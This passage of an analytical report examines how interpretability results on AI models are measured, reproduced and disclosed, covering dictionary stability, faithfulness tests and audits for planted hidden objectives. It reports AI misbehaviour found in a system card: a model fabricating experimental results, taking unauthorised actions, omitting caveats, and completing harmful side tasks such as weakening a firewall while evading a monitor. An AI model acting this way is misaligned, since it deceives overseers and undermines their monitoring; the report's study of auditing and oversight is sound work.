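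Replacement models raise the same problem. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Because the dictionaries were of different kinds, the researchers first checked how often each replacement model chose the same next token as the original. At the smallest size, the two agreed on 98.7% of tokens, and the paper concludes that poor dictionaries can't explain why it found no circuit of one type there. Ameisen and colleagues reported only 50% agreement for their small model, but they left out the easy tokens. The 98.7% comes from prompts for a particular task, where the next token may be easy to predict.

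Checking agreement before comparing circuits is good practice. It still leaves open whether the replacement model reaches the same token by the same route.

### The same training with a different random seed

A comparison between developers means little if one developer would get a different result by running the same analysis twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They matched each feature to one in the other dictionary, by encoder direction and by decoder direction, and counted it as shared if both matches gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

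Two dictionaries for Pythia-160M, a small open model, with about 33,000 entries each, shared 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap shrank as dictionaries became wider or had more active features, and grew with longer training.

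Some of the features without a partner had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest partner in the second dictionary was active on single characters inside longer words. A developer whose training run produced the second dictionary could have honestly reported that it contained no feature for those citations.

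Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% of features shared. But those studies used smaller dictionaries and a different activation function, ReLU, which Paulo and Belrose also found more stable.

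*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that, across 96 dictionaries trained for one layer of GPT-2, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 30% for Llama either, since it comes from a smaller model and a smaller dictionary, and from comparing only the decoder directions. The paper's main result is about the features that almost never reappear. Switching them off did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. Together, the unstable features also cover a region of activation space that is similar across seeds, so the dictionaries seem to divide the same region in different ways.

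A developer can therefore expect to reproduce an FVE but not a list of features. The unstable features were also rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. This is a problem for anyone looking for a rare concept, such as an unusual kind of deception.

Less training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns* reports that reconstructions from dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens for Gemma 2 2B preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as those from a dictionary trained on 500 million. Yet by Paulo and Belrose's rule, only 2.2% of the features of one design (BatchTopK) matched the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Two runs on the full 500 million tokens with different seeds might not match much better, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the amount of data.

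Shared seeds can also make results look more repeatable than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Other researchers had reported that features in the dictionaries for neighbouring layers match well, and some of that agreement may come from the shared seed.

### Criteria that disagree about the same explanation

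Even if two developers explain the same answer from the same model, the choice of faithfulness test can decide which explanation looks better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for explanations that name the parts of an input that mattered most. It compares three criteria and shows that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

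An invented loan application illustrates two of the criteria. A model gives a score of 0.90 in favour of refusing the loan. One explanation names the applicant's missed payments and the other names their high debt.

| | Missed payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Score with only this information | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Lost by keeping only this (sufficiency, lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Score without this information | 0.80 | 0.65 |
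| Lost by removing this (comprehensiveness, higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Missed payments are the better explanation by sufficiency, and high debt is better by comprehensiveness. Both can be true because something else in the application, such as late rent, can make up for removing the missed payments but not the debt. The third criterion, infidelity, requires a numerical weight for each part of the input and measures how well the weights predict the change in the score when the input changes.

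Shanklin and colleagues argue that the definition of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so better measurement won't remove the disagreement. An evaluator has to decide which claim to take from the explanation, which comparisons test it and how to combine the results. They don't discuss circuits, but circuit tests involve the same choices. Running a circuit alone resembles a sufficiency test, and removing it from the model resembles a comprehensiveness test. Miller and colleagues found that circuit scores also change with the ablation and averaging methods. A developer who reports only one of the two tests could have picked the more flattering one, so reports should include both.

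### Common tests, a shared model and recomputation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the most developed attempt at comparable numbers, *SAEBench*, which consists of eight kinds of test. They ran it on more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, with L0 from 20 to 1,000, mostly for the middle layers of two open models. The variety of tests matters because Matryoshka dictionaries were slightly worse than others at reconstruction but best on five of the eight tests. Karvonen and colleagues advise developers of new methods to train dictionaries with L0 from 20 to 200 and compare them with baselines at the same sparsity, since many of the scores depend strongly on L0.

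Using SAEBench's shared code removes some differences between developers' results, but the benchmark measures loss recovered against zero ablation, which makes almost any dictionary look good. Two of its tests, causal editing and the removal of dangerous knowledge, run only on Google's Gemma models. SAEBench covers only dictionaries, so it can't compare attribution graphs, NLAs or audits.

The tests are also noisy. Chanin ran each one five times on the same dictionary, varying the test's random seed, and used the spread to calculate the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be chance. For sparse probing with one feature, it was 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between trained dictionaries and the best random baseline, and a gap that small needs more than one run of each to confirm.

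He then trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka dictionary, each from three seeds. On several tests, including sparse probing with one feature, a different variant scored best with each seed. When the dictionaries were very different, the tests tended to agree on their order, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the similar variants it was 0.08, close to no agreement. SAEBench can therefore identify a bad dictionary, but a developer shouldn't claim to be ahead of a competitor by a few hundredths.

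Developers would also have to run the benchmark in the same way. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, collected 22 of the reports that developers publish with new models. They point out that developers often test different things and that results on the same benchmark may come from different versions, tools or settings.

The numbers would be more comparable if every developer ran its method on the same open model, such as Gemma 2 2B, at the same layers and on the same text. The remaining differences would then come from the method. This is feasible, since several laboratories have already drawn attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. The comparison would show whose method is better on Gemma, but not how well each method works on its developer's own product. Using the same method, Ameisen and colleagues found that reconstruction error was almost twice as large on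 Claude 3.5 Haiku as on their small research model. Developers could also tune their methods to the shared model, unless someone else chose the layers and text after the methods were final.

Of the three, only independent recomputation tests the published number. Outsiders already do it for open dictionaries. For a closed model, a developer could publish six numbers for each token in a random sample: the squared error, the squared distance from the average activation, the number of active features and the three losses used to calculate loss recovered. For a million tokens, the file would be about 24 megabytes. Readers could then calculate FVE, L0 and loss recovered by any formula and for any part of the sample, although they would have to trust that the developer's file is accurate.

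To test whether a dictionary's features are repeatable, someone has to train it again from a different random seed, because recomputing a score from the same dictionary doesn't show whether the features would reappear.

### Choosing the layer, the data or the run

Selective reporting is the simplest way to inflate a score. The developer of an image generator like FLUX could truthfully report an error of 0.1% or 30%, depending on which block of the model it picked, and readers couldn't tell from the number alone which block that was.

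A developer could also choose training data to suit the score it plans to publish. *Diminishing Returns* compares dictionaries trained on a random sample of activations with dictionaries trained on a sample chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied sample contained longer activations, by 29% on average for the smallest sample from Gemma. Dictionaries trained on it had better automatic interpretability scores in 79% of the matched comparisons but worse reconstruction.

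Developers can inflate a score even by rerunning the same test on the same dictionary and reporting the best result. On one of the tests that Chanin advises against, which measures how precisely researchers can remove a concept, a single dictionary scored 0.094 on average with a standard deviation of 0.021. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of 20 runs would score about 0.133, or 42% above the average.

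Publishing the score for every layer, every seed and a fixed set of texts exposes this kind of selection. Google released dictionaries for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, so anyone can look for the bad layers. But a developer could still produce several complete tables and publish only the best one. To guard against this, the developer could file a plan with an outsider beforehand that states the layers, texts and number of runs. Without such a plan, there is no good way to detect discarded runs afterwards.

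### Raising L0

A developer can also lower the error by allowing more active features. The Gemma 4 E2B dictionary reaches its FVE of 97% with about 1,151 active features per token. The model's activations have 1,536 dimensions, and k random directions capture on average a share k/d of the squared length of a d-dimensional vector. So 1,151 random directions, kept the same for every token and used with positive or negative coefficients, would explain about 1,151 / 1,536, or 75%, of the variance without any training.

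Developers can make the effect visible by disclosing a curve of the error over a wide range of L0, along with the score of an untrained or partly random dictionary at the same L0 as the trained one. A reader who sees that a dictionary scored 97% will judge it differently if they also see that an untrained one scored 75%.

### A better score from a wrong dictionary

A developer who wanted to avoid this could choose a low L0 and then look for the dictionary with the smallest error. Most dictionary research has worked this way, and it can make the explanation worse even when no one intends to mislead.

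Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for illness and hospitals, each with a strength of 1 whenever the concept is present. Texts often mention both. One dictionary has the two correct entries, while another has an entry for illness and an entry that combines illness and hospitals. If only one feature may be active at a time, the squared errors are as follows.

| Text mentions | Share of tokens | Error of the correct dictionary | Error of the mixed dictionary |
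|---|---|---|---|
| Illness only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Hospitals only | 20% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The mixed dictionary has a sixth of the correct dictionary's error, although it has no entry for hospitals. If two features can be active at once, the correct dictionary's error falls to zero. The mixed dictionary's error stays at 0.1, because it would have to subtract illness from its combined entry to represent hospitals alone, and features can only add to the reconstruction.

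Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which about 11 were present at a time. A dictionary trained with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. One trained with an L0 of 5 had an average squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A chart of reconstruction against sparsity would lead a researcher to reject the correct dictionary.

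When L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In a smaller test with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started from the correct dictionary and set L0 to 1.8 instead of the true 2. Four of the features tended to occur with the fifth, and each of their entries absorbed part of it. When those four tended to occur without the fifth, their entries absorbed a negative amount of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, some small change away from the correct dictionary always lowers the error.

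An L0 that is too high also damages the dictionary, but less than one that is too low. At an L0 of 18 instead of 11, many entries were still correct, whereas at 5 every entry was wrong to some degree. Lowering L0 from a high value to 11 during training recovered all the features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not.

In a real model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the dictionary's entries are, since entries that have absorbed the same features point in more similar directions. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best at about the same L0. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so their entries may mix several features.

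The evidence is weaker for real models than for the artificial data. The similarity curve for Gemma has a long flat stretch, so it is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the right one. In one dictionary with an L0 of 750, some entries seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. If so, no single L0 is right for all of them. The argument also assumes that concepts are straight directions, which Hindupur and colleagues dispute in some cases. A developer can publish the similarity and probing scores across the full range of L0, but this inflation has no complete remedy.

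Developers can also improve the number by adjusting the dictionary to the final test. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes training the dictionary partly to preserve the model's predictions during a short extra stage on the last 25 million tokens. This cut the rise in loss by 20% to 50%. On SAEBench's other tests, some scores went up and others went down. The extra stage is legitimate and may help with circuit analysis, but a reader who saw only the lower loss would probably assume that the features had improved too.

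### Changing the denominator

A developer can also inflate its results by changing the denominator without changing the analysis. The choice of ablation, the treatment of a few huge activations and the order of averaging can each raise a score. An audit also looks far more precise if its developer gives the sample size as 896 runs instead of 14 planted behaviours.

A score inflated by the choice of denominator is easier to correct than one inflated in other ways. If the developer publishes the raw quantities (the three losses, the squared error, the total variance and the counts), anyone can recalculate the score with a different denominator. Publishing them takes the developer little extra work.

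### Publishing only the prompts that worked

Lindsey and colleagues at least published a success rate alongside their worked examples, but they chose the prompts and judged the insights themselves.

A random sample fixes part of this problem. If a method gives a usable explanation for 10 of 40 randomly drawn prompts, the estimated success rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 41%. With 25 of 100, the interval narrows to 17% to 35%. Reading a hundred attribution graphs is a lot of work, but a developer needs a sample of about this size to claim that its method works on "most" prompts.

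The sample also needs a fixed source and a fixed standard for success. Prompts drawn at random from a list of simple factual questions will give a higher success rate than prompts drawn from real user requests. If analysts decide what counts as an explanation after reading the graphs, the standard can drift towards whatever they found. To avoid this, they can write down the source, the number of prompts and the definition of success in advance, and have a second person grade the results without seeing the first grader's decisions. Nobody has an objective definition of a satisfying insight, so two developers with honest samples may still report rates that can't be compared.

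### Counting error terms as explained

Calling a local replacement model "100% faithful" counts the dictionary's errors as part of the explanation, because the model adds them back as constants. A dictionary with no features would get the same score, so comparing against this null baseline reveals the inflation.

Figures measured without the correction constants are a more accurate guide to how well the imitation works. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 imitated blocks without adding correction terms and generated images for 512 prompts. The images kept the overall composition and object placement but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. For an attribution graph, the replacement score serves a similar purpose, so it belongs next to the completeness score.

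Neither figure covers attention. *DifFRACT* leaves it as in the original model, and attribution graphs freeze it. A developer can state this omission, but no accepted score measures how much of the behaviour depends on the unexplained attention.

### Knowing the answer to a planted test

Analysts who know what they are looking for can make choices that an ordinary auditor couldn't, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they chose which layer to read. Analysts can benefit from this without bad intentions.

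Choosing which result to keep, even from a few attempts, can raise a reported success rate a lot. Suppose a tool finds a planted objective in 15% of attempts, and the analysts try it at five layers and keep the layer that works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. An analyst who didn't know the answer would have five reports, usually with four or five of them wrong, and no way to tell which, if any, was right.

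The clean solution is for a third party to plant the mechanisms, include some models without any, and withhold the answers until the analysts submit their report. The analysts would also have to fix the layer, the time budget and the grading rules beforehand. Treutlein and colleagues' sabotage audit partly followed this design.

However, a planted objective stops being a reliable test once it is public, because human auditors and later language models may already know it. Someone has to keep planting new ones, and for a closed model that person needs permission to train it. A third party also can't remove the difference between planted and natural objectives. A team that has learned to find the kind of objective researchers like to plant will have a low miss rate on new planted objectives, but its miss rate on natural ones will still be unknown.

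## What developers disclose now, and what a checkable disclosure would contain

When an AI company releases a large model, it usually publishes a system card, a document about the tests it ran and the risks it sees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Four of those pages cover the model's internals, listing ten patterns that the researchers noticed and illustrating two. Anthropic does not state there how many transcripts it examined, how often its readings of the activations are wrong or how often the method misses something, and it mentions no outside check.

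### Reading Mythos 5.1 with an NLA

Anthropic calls this part a white-box analysis, because the testers can see the model's activations as well as its answers. The analysis started from transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. A version of Claude used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to help it read them. It looked for places where the NLA's descriptions differed from what the model had written or included something the model's behaviour didn't show. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups.

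In one pattern, the model leaves out a caveat it seems to consider important. In others, it takes an unauthorised action in an environment it thinks is fake, or seems to have chosen a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic found the patterns consistent with those in earlier models and saw none as a sign of significant misalignment.

A review of only flagged transcripts can explain suspicious behaviour, but it can't find an objective if the transcripts it affects look ordinary. If monitoring flagged 56 of every 100 transcripts affected by a hidden objective, even a perfect investigator would miss the other 44. An investigator who recognised half of the flagged ones would miss 72. Anthropic also discloses that most of the transcripts, and all of the activations, came from an early snapshot of the model. Later training could have removed some patterns or introduced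 others.

Both worked examples are plausible, but each could be interpreted another way. In the first, the model behaved well over many simulated months of talking to a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody in the conversation mentioned graders, yet the NLA described it several times as a graded exercise, once as a "reward-model scoring example". The conversation was an artificial test, so the activations may reflect its artificial wording, as Šekrst and Geld argue about similar readings. NLA descriptions of real conversations with dependent users would be a useful control.

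In the second example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one version had won decisively in its runs. It had no tools for running code, so anyone with the transcript can see that the claim is false. The NLA's output describes the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary", which suggests that the model represented the claim as invented. But the NLA's verbalizer is itself a language model, and it may have worked out from the activation that no run had taken place.

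A developer could test this reading without planting anything, because tool logs record whether a model ran its code. It could take 100 sessions with real test results and 100 with invented ones, and count how often the descriptions mention fabrication in each group. If they did so in 70 of the invented cases and 3 of the real ones, the readings would be informative. If the counts were 70 and 60, the readings would mostly reflect a tendency to flag any test results as suspect.

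### Figures for the other tests in the same card

Anthropic gives much more detail about the rest of its alignment testing.

| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Sample | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated conversations that probe for bad behaviour | About 4,100 investigations | Average scores with 95% intervals |
| Honesty under pressure | 904 prompts | Honesty rate with a 95% interval |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities (sandbagging) | 800 randomly drawn transcripts | No transcript scored above 1 out of 10 |
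| Harmful side tasks on a Linux machine | Attempts weighted so that each task counts equally | 13% or 22% completed undetected, with 95% intervals |
| Review of internals with an NLA | Not stated | Ten patterns, two examples |

Readers can calculate which rates these figures rule out. For example, 300 of the 800 transcripts checked for sandbagging came from cybersecurity tests. Finding no sandbagging in those 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, or higher if the grading model misses some cases.

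The Linux test already resembles a test with planted mechanisms. Anthropic instructed the model to finish an ordinary task and a harmful one, such as weakening a firewall, while another Claude model monitored the full transcript. Without extended thinking, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task undetected in about 22% of attempts. Under a prompt that limited it to one short sentence per turn, it completed the task, detected or not, in about half of attempts. If both figures come from the same attempts, the monitor missed roughly 44% of the harmful tasks that the model completed. The 22% is lower because its denominator also includes attempts in which the model failed to complete the harmful task.

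Anthropic also searched for the prompts that made each model hardest to catch and reported the highest rate, so its selective reporting went against its own interest. The equivalent for interpretability would be to publish results for the layer where the method works worst.

According to the card, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behaviour 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them. The difference probably matters little, but it is indirectly relevant to the white-box review, which relies on Claude to investigate and sort Claude's transcripts. A developer that uses its own models as judges can measure and publish this bias.

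### What the research papers add

Anthropic's researchers have measured much of what the white-box section leaves out, but mainly for Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the share of unsupported claims, a control on ordinary coding sessions and the success rate of auditing agents. Anthropic cites their paper in the Mythos 5.1 card, so readers who follow the reference learn that the method makes mistakes. However, the rates for Opus 4.6 may not hold for Mythos 5.1.

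Anthropic could quickly measure the false-statement rate again by running the same automated check on the Mythos NLA, but measuring the miss rate would take far more work.

System cards vary in how much white-box material they include. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists 26 pages of it in its table of contents, compared with four for Mythos 5.1, a later and larger model. A page count doesn't measure evidence, and a short section that reports an error rate would be easier to check than a long one with many examples.

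### Outside testers and OpenAI's monitoring

Outsiders test these models, but mostly for other things. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. It had ten business days of access through the API, the interface that customers' programs use. METR used five tasks to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and states that its summary doesn't assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

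Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes external findings as consistent with the company's own judgement about AI research ability. It refers readers to a company risk report for the judgement that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. Readers who see "external testing" in a system card should therefore check which claim the testers examined.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable broadly released model at the time, includes evidence from monitoring behaviour. In simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. The sample is clear, but interpreting the comparison requires knowing the monitor's miss rate for each model. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as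 many flags even if it misbehaved as often as Sol.

Interpretability evidence matters more when tests become less reliable at predicting a model's behaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models remarked on the possibility of being in a test more frequently than earlier Claude models from recent months. The company conceded that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use, and named interpretability research among its other sources of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before release.

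### What the rules and commitments produce

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework documents how the company assesses and reduces serious risks under the legal regimes that apply to it, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, Anthropic engages outside evaluators and considers their input when it judges risks and makes launch decisions. New York is preparing to enforce its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act, from January 2027. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, reports that the state's attorney general has created a unit to enforce it.

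Anthropic has also committed, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish the findings. The Mythos 5.1 card fulfils that commitment, but its interpretability section gives no error rate. A developer can therefore meet a general duty to assess and publish by writing about a model's internals without giving any number that outsiders could check.

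The gap matters most for claims of absence. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models covered. Anthropic supports it with four arguments: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the particular training its models received, and its alignment assessment. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the white-box review is part of the alignment assessment and is used to check whether the other tests are reliable. Without a miss rate for the review, readers can't tell how much support it adds.

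### Two reporting templates

Researchers in neighbouring fields have already written templates for this kind of disclosure. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item reporting checklist for methods that divide one prediction among the parts of the input. They argue that every such method makes assumptions, which a report should state along with the result. They cite an earlier study in which six methods often ranked the inputs behind the same prediction differently, with a median rank correlation below 0.5.

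An invented example shows why the assumptions matter. A loan model predicts 0.9 for an applicant, against an average of 0.5. The data contain the applicant's income in both dollars and euros, but the model uses only the dollar figure. A common method of explaining this result uses Shapley values, which average what each input adds to the prediction over every order in which the inputs could become known. Computing them requires defining what the model would predict when an input is unknown.

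One definition replaces the unknown input with values from other applicants, regardless of the known inputs. The dollar figure then gets all 0.4 of the difference, and the euro figure gets nothing. Another definition uses only values consistent with the known inputs. Knowing the euro figure then reveals the dollar figure, so each gets 0.2. The first definition shows which inputs the model uses, while the second shows which inputs help predict its output. If a report gives only the numbers, readers can't tell which definition it used.

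Sarpong and Commey don't cover circuits in any depth, but their five choices have close counterparts there.

| Choice to report | Question | Counterpart in a circuit or attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a part to be absent? | Whether the test disables whole heads or single connections |
| Reference | Compared with what? | Replacement by zero, an average or a value from another prompt |
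| Perturbation distribution | Which nearby inputs count? | The prompts that supply the averages or replacements |
| Path | By what route does the input change? | How strongly researchers push a feature up or down |
| Conservation rule | Which quantity do the parts share out? | How a graph rescales its connections before adding up influence |

The indirect-object circuit would have needed the first three entries for readers to make sense of its 87%.

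In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examine reports of benchmark scores. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who produce or use evaluations, and built a system that collects published results and marks what is missing. The system checks whether someone could reproduce a result, how complete its documentation is, whether the developer or a third party reported it, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

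Reuel and colleagues applied the system to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and a third party had reported comparable results, developers had filled in 0.0% of the fields for these settings and third parties 16.6%. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. In about half of the groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

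These figures concern benchmarks that many people can run. Interpretability scores for closed models are harder to reproduce, so they need fuller documentation. Reuel and colleagues trace each benchmark score through several levels, for example from 0.994 on a mathematics benchmark to the version, subset and scoring rule behind it. Developers could trace a fraction of variance explained (FVE) in the same way to the model version, layer, text sample, tokens counted and formula.

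They also accept partly completed cards, because they consider a partial record still comparable, and fill many fields automatically from existing sources. This makes adoption easier, but the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled, which suggests that a voluntary form can stay mostly empty. Their comparison lists STREAM, a reporting standard for biological evaluations, as covering only part of what a full report needs. A report on a model's internals would also need entries for planted mechanisms, false alarms and null baselines.

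### An invented disclosure

The entry below is invented, including Company A, Model Q and all the figures. The company wants to claim that it looked for hidden objectives in a coding model and found none.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The audit found no hidden objective that affects Model Q's coding work |
| Scope | The released version of the model; one layer out of 60; coding sessions in English |
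| Method | An auditing agent that can chat with the model and read NLA descriptions; ten hours and one report per model |
| Distribution | 400 sessions drawn at random from one week of internal use, under a sampling plan filed beforehand with an outside laboratory |
| Score and null baseline, reconstruction | FVE of 0.71; an NLA that describes only the last word of the text gets 0.64 |
| Score and null baseline, false statements | The session doesn't support 61% of 1,000 specific statements; a randomly chosen other session doesn't support 94% of them |
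| Share of prompts that failed | In 92 of 400 sessions (23%, interval 19% to 27%), two graders found no usable account of what the model was doing |
| Planted tests | 60 versions of the model, each with a different objective; the agent missed 15 (25%, interval 15% to 38%); with chat alone it missed 21 (35%, interval 23% to 48%) |
| False alarms | 3 of 60 harmless versions (5%, interval 1% to 14%) |
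| Not examined | Attention; the other 59 layers; other languages; sessions longer than 100,000 tokens; objectives that arise without planting |
| Recomputed by | An outside laboratory, which checked the 1,000 statements, regraded all 120 audit reports and recalculated the FVE from a file of errors for each token, without access to the weights |

The null baselines change how the first scores look. Most of the 0.71 FVE comes from describing the last word, so the score is less impressive than it seems. The descriptions clearly carry information about the session despite a false-statement rate of 61%, because only 6% of the same statements fit a different session.

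The planted tests give readers a way to use the clean result. With a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, a clean result divides the odds of a hidden objective by

(1 − f) / m = 0.95 / 0.25 = 3.8

A reader who puts the odds at 1 to 9 before the audit should put them at about 1 to 34 afterwards, a probability of 2.8%. The factor by which the odds fall is 2.3 at the unfavourable ends of both intervals and 6.6 at the favourable ends. A risk report could state this factor next to the words it uses for likelihood.

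The entry is less convincing about whether the NLA helped. Missed objectives fell from 21 with chat alone to 15 with the NLA, but the two intervals overlap. Because both audits examined the same 60 models, the company should also publish where they disagreed. If the NLA audit caught six objectives that chat alone missed, and missed none that chat alone caught, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. If it caught ten and missed four, the net gain would still be six, but the probability would be about 18%.

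The row on what the audit left out limits the claim further, because Company A read only one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs at another layer never mentioned the reward model in a planted objective. Company A's 25% miss rate already includes misses from reading one layer for objectives like the planted ones, but it can't cover natural objectives that are visible only at other layers.

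### What outsiders can verify without the weights

Outsiders will usually have to check such an entry without the model's weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models released that month by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and nobody outside those companies can download any of them.

| Field | What an outsider can verify | What still depends on the company |
|---|---|---|
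| False statements | The whole rate, given the texts and descriptions | That the company published every description from the sample |
| FVE | The arithmetic, from the errors for each token | That the errors are genuine |
| Share of prompts that failed | The grading, from the published accounts | That the sample was random, unless the outsider drew it |
| Planted tests and false alarms | The counts, if the outsider chose the objectives and kept the answers | That the company trained the versions as agreed |
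| Scope and what was not examined | Whether the entries are present and fit the claim | Whether they are complete |

The false-statement rate is the best candidate for a first requirement, because outsiders can check it fully when the analyzed text is published. For private conversations, a trusted reader would have to check the rate, or it would have to be measured on a sample of public documents instead.

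In a short visit, an outsider could check whether a file of errors is genuine by picking 100 entries at random and watching the company recalculate them. If someone had altered 5% of the entries, this check would find at least one of them 99.4% of the time. It wouldn't reveal whether the company had chosen a layer or text sample that gave flattering results, so the company has to set its sampling plan before it has any results.

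Outsiders with API access can also test some of a reading's predictions. One of the Mythos 5.1 patterns is that the model leaves out a caveat it considers important. An outsider could run the prompts for which the company reports this pattern, ask the model after each response whether it left anything out, and compare the answers with those on similar prompts without the pattern. If the model names a missing caveat equally often in both groups, the reading had no predictive value in this test. If it does so more often where the NLA detected an omission, that is modest support for the reading, because the follow-up question can also lead the model to invent a caveat.

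### Secrecy, cost and poor metrics

Companies have reasons to withhold some of this information. The width of a dictionary, the number of layers and the model's loss on a sample of text reveal something about how a company built its model. Losses on particular documents can also hint at whether the model trained on them. Measuring loss on text published after the model's knowledge cutoff (June 2026 for Mythos 5.1) would avoid this problem. An outside laboratory could keep the remaining technical details confidential and publish only the recalculated scores. Anthropic already publishes a redacted version of its risk report, so a company can withhold a passage and still disclose that it exists.

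Details of the planted tests are more sensitive. Publishing a list of the objectives that an audit missed would help anyone who wanted to hide one, and would spoil those tests for later audits. Publishing only the number missed is much less risky, so the company can publish the counts and let the outsider keep the list.

Planted tests also take time and computing power. The invented audit needs 120 specially trained versions of one model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then announced two more models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The gaps were 39, 21 and 48 days, and a full set of planted tests for each release could take up much of that time.

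A company could run the full set of tests on a smaller model of the same family and only a few on the released model, as long as it states which model each failure rate belongs to. The smaller model's rates may be too optimistic, since reconstruction was worse on Claude 3.5 Haiku than on a small research model. Tests whose answer can be checked directly, such as whether the model really ran its code, are much easier to run because they don't require training another version of the model. They can't replace a search for hidden objectives, because they only measure whether an interpretation is right about one kind of behaviour.

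Disclosure can also put an honest company at a disadvantage. Company A admits that 61% of its specific statements are unsupported and that its audit misses a quarter of planted objectives. A competitor that prints two convincing examples may look more reliable to a casual reader. Requiring both to fill in the same fields would remove this advantage, but a company that finds the fields too expensive to complete might stop publishing interpretability findings, leaving outsiders with less information than they have now.

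The requirements could depend on how the company uses a finding. A worked example that only illustrates how a model solves a puzzle needs the prompt, the method and the number of attempts. A company that uses an interpretability result to argue that its model is safe to release should provide the full entry, including the miss rate. The Mythos 5.1 review falls between these cases because Anthropic presents the patterns as interesting findings but also uses the review to support the reliability of its alignment assessment.

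The most serious objection to a mandatory number is that regulators might choose a bad one. If a rule written in 2024 had required companies to report the share of loss recovered, OpenAI could have complied by reporting 98.2% for a dictionary that lowered GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. If the rule had required one of the concept-removal scores that Chanin later tested, it might have favoured dictionaries that scored higher than a perfect one. A company that must reach a threshold on such a score has a reason to train for it even after researchers have found the flaw.

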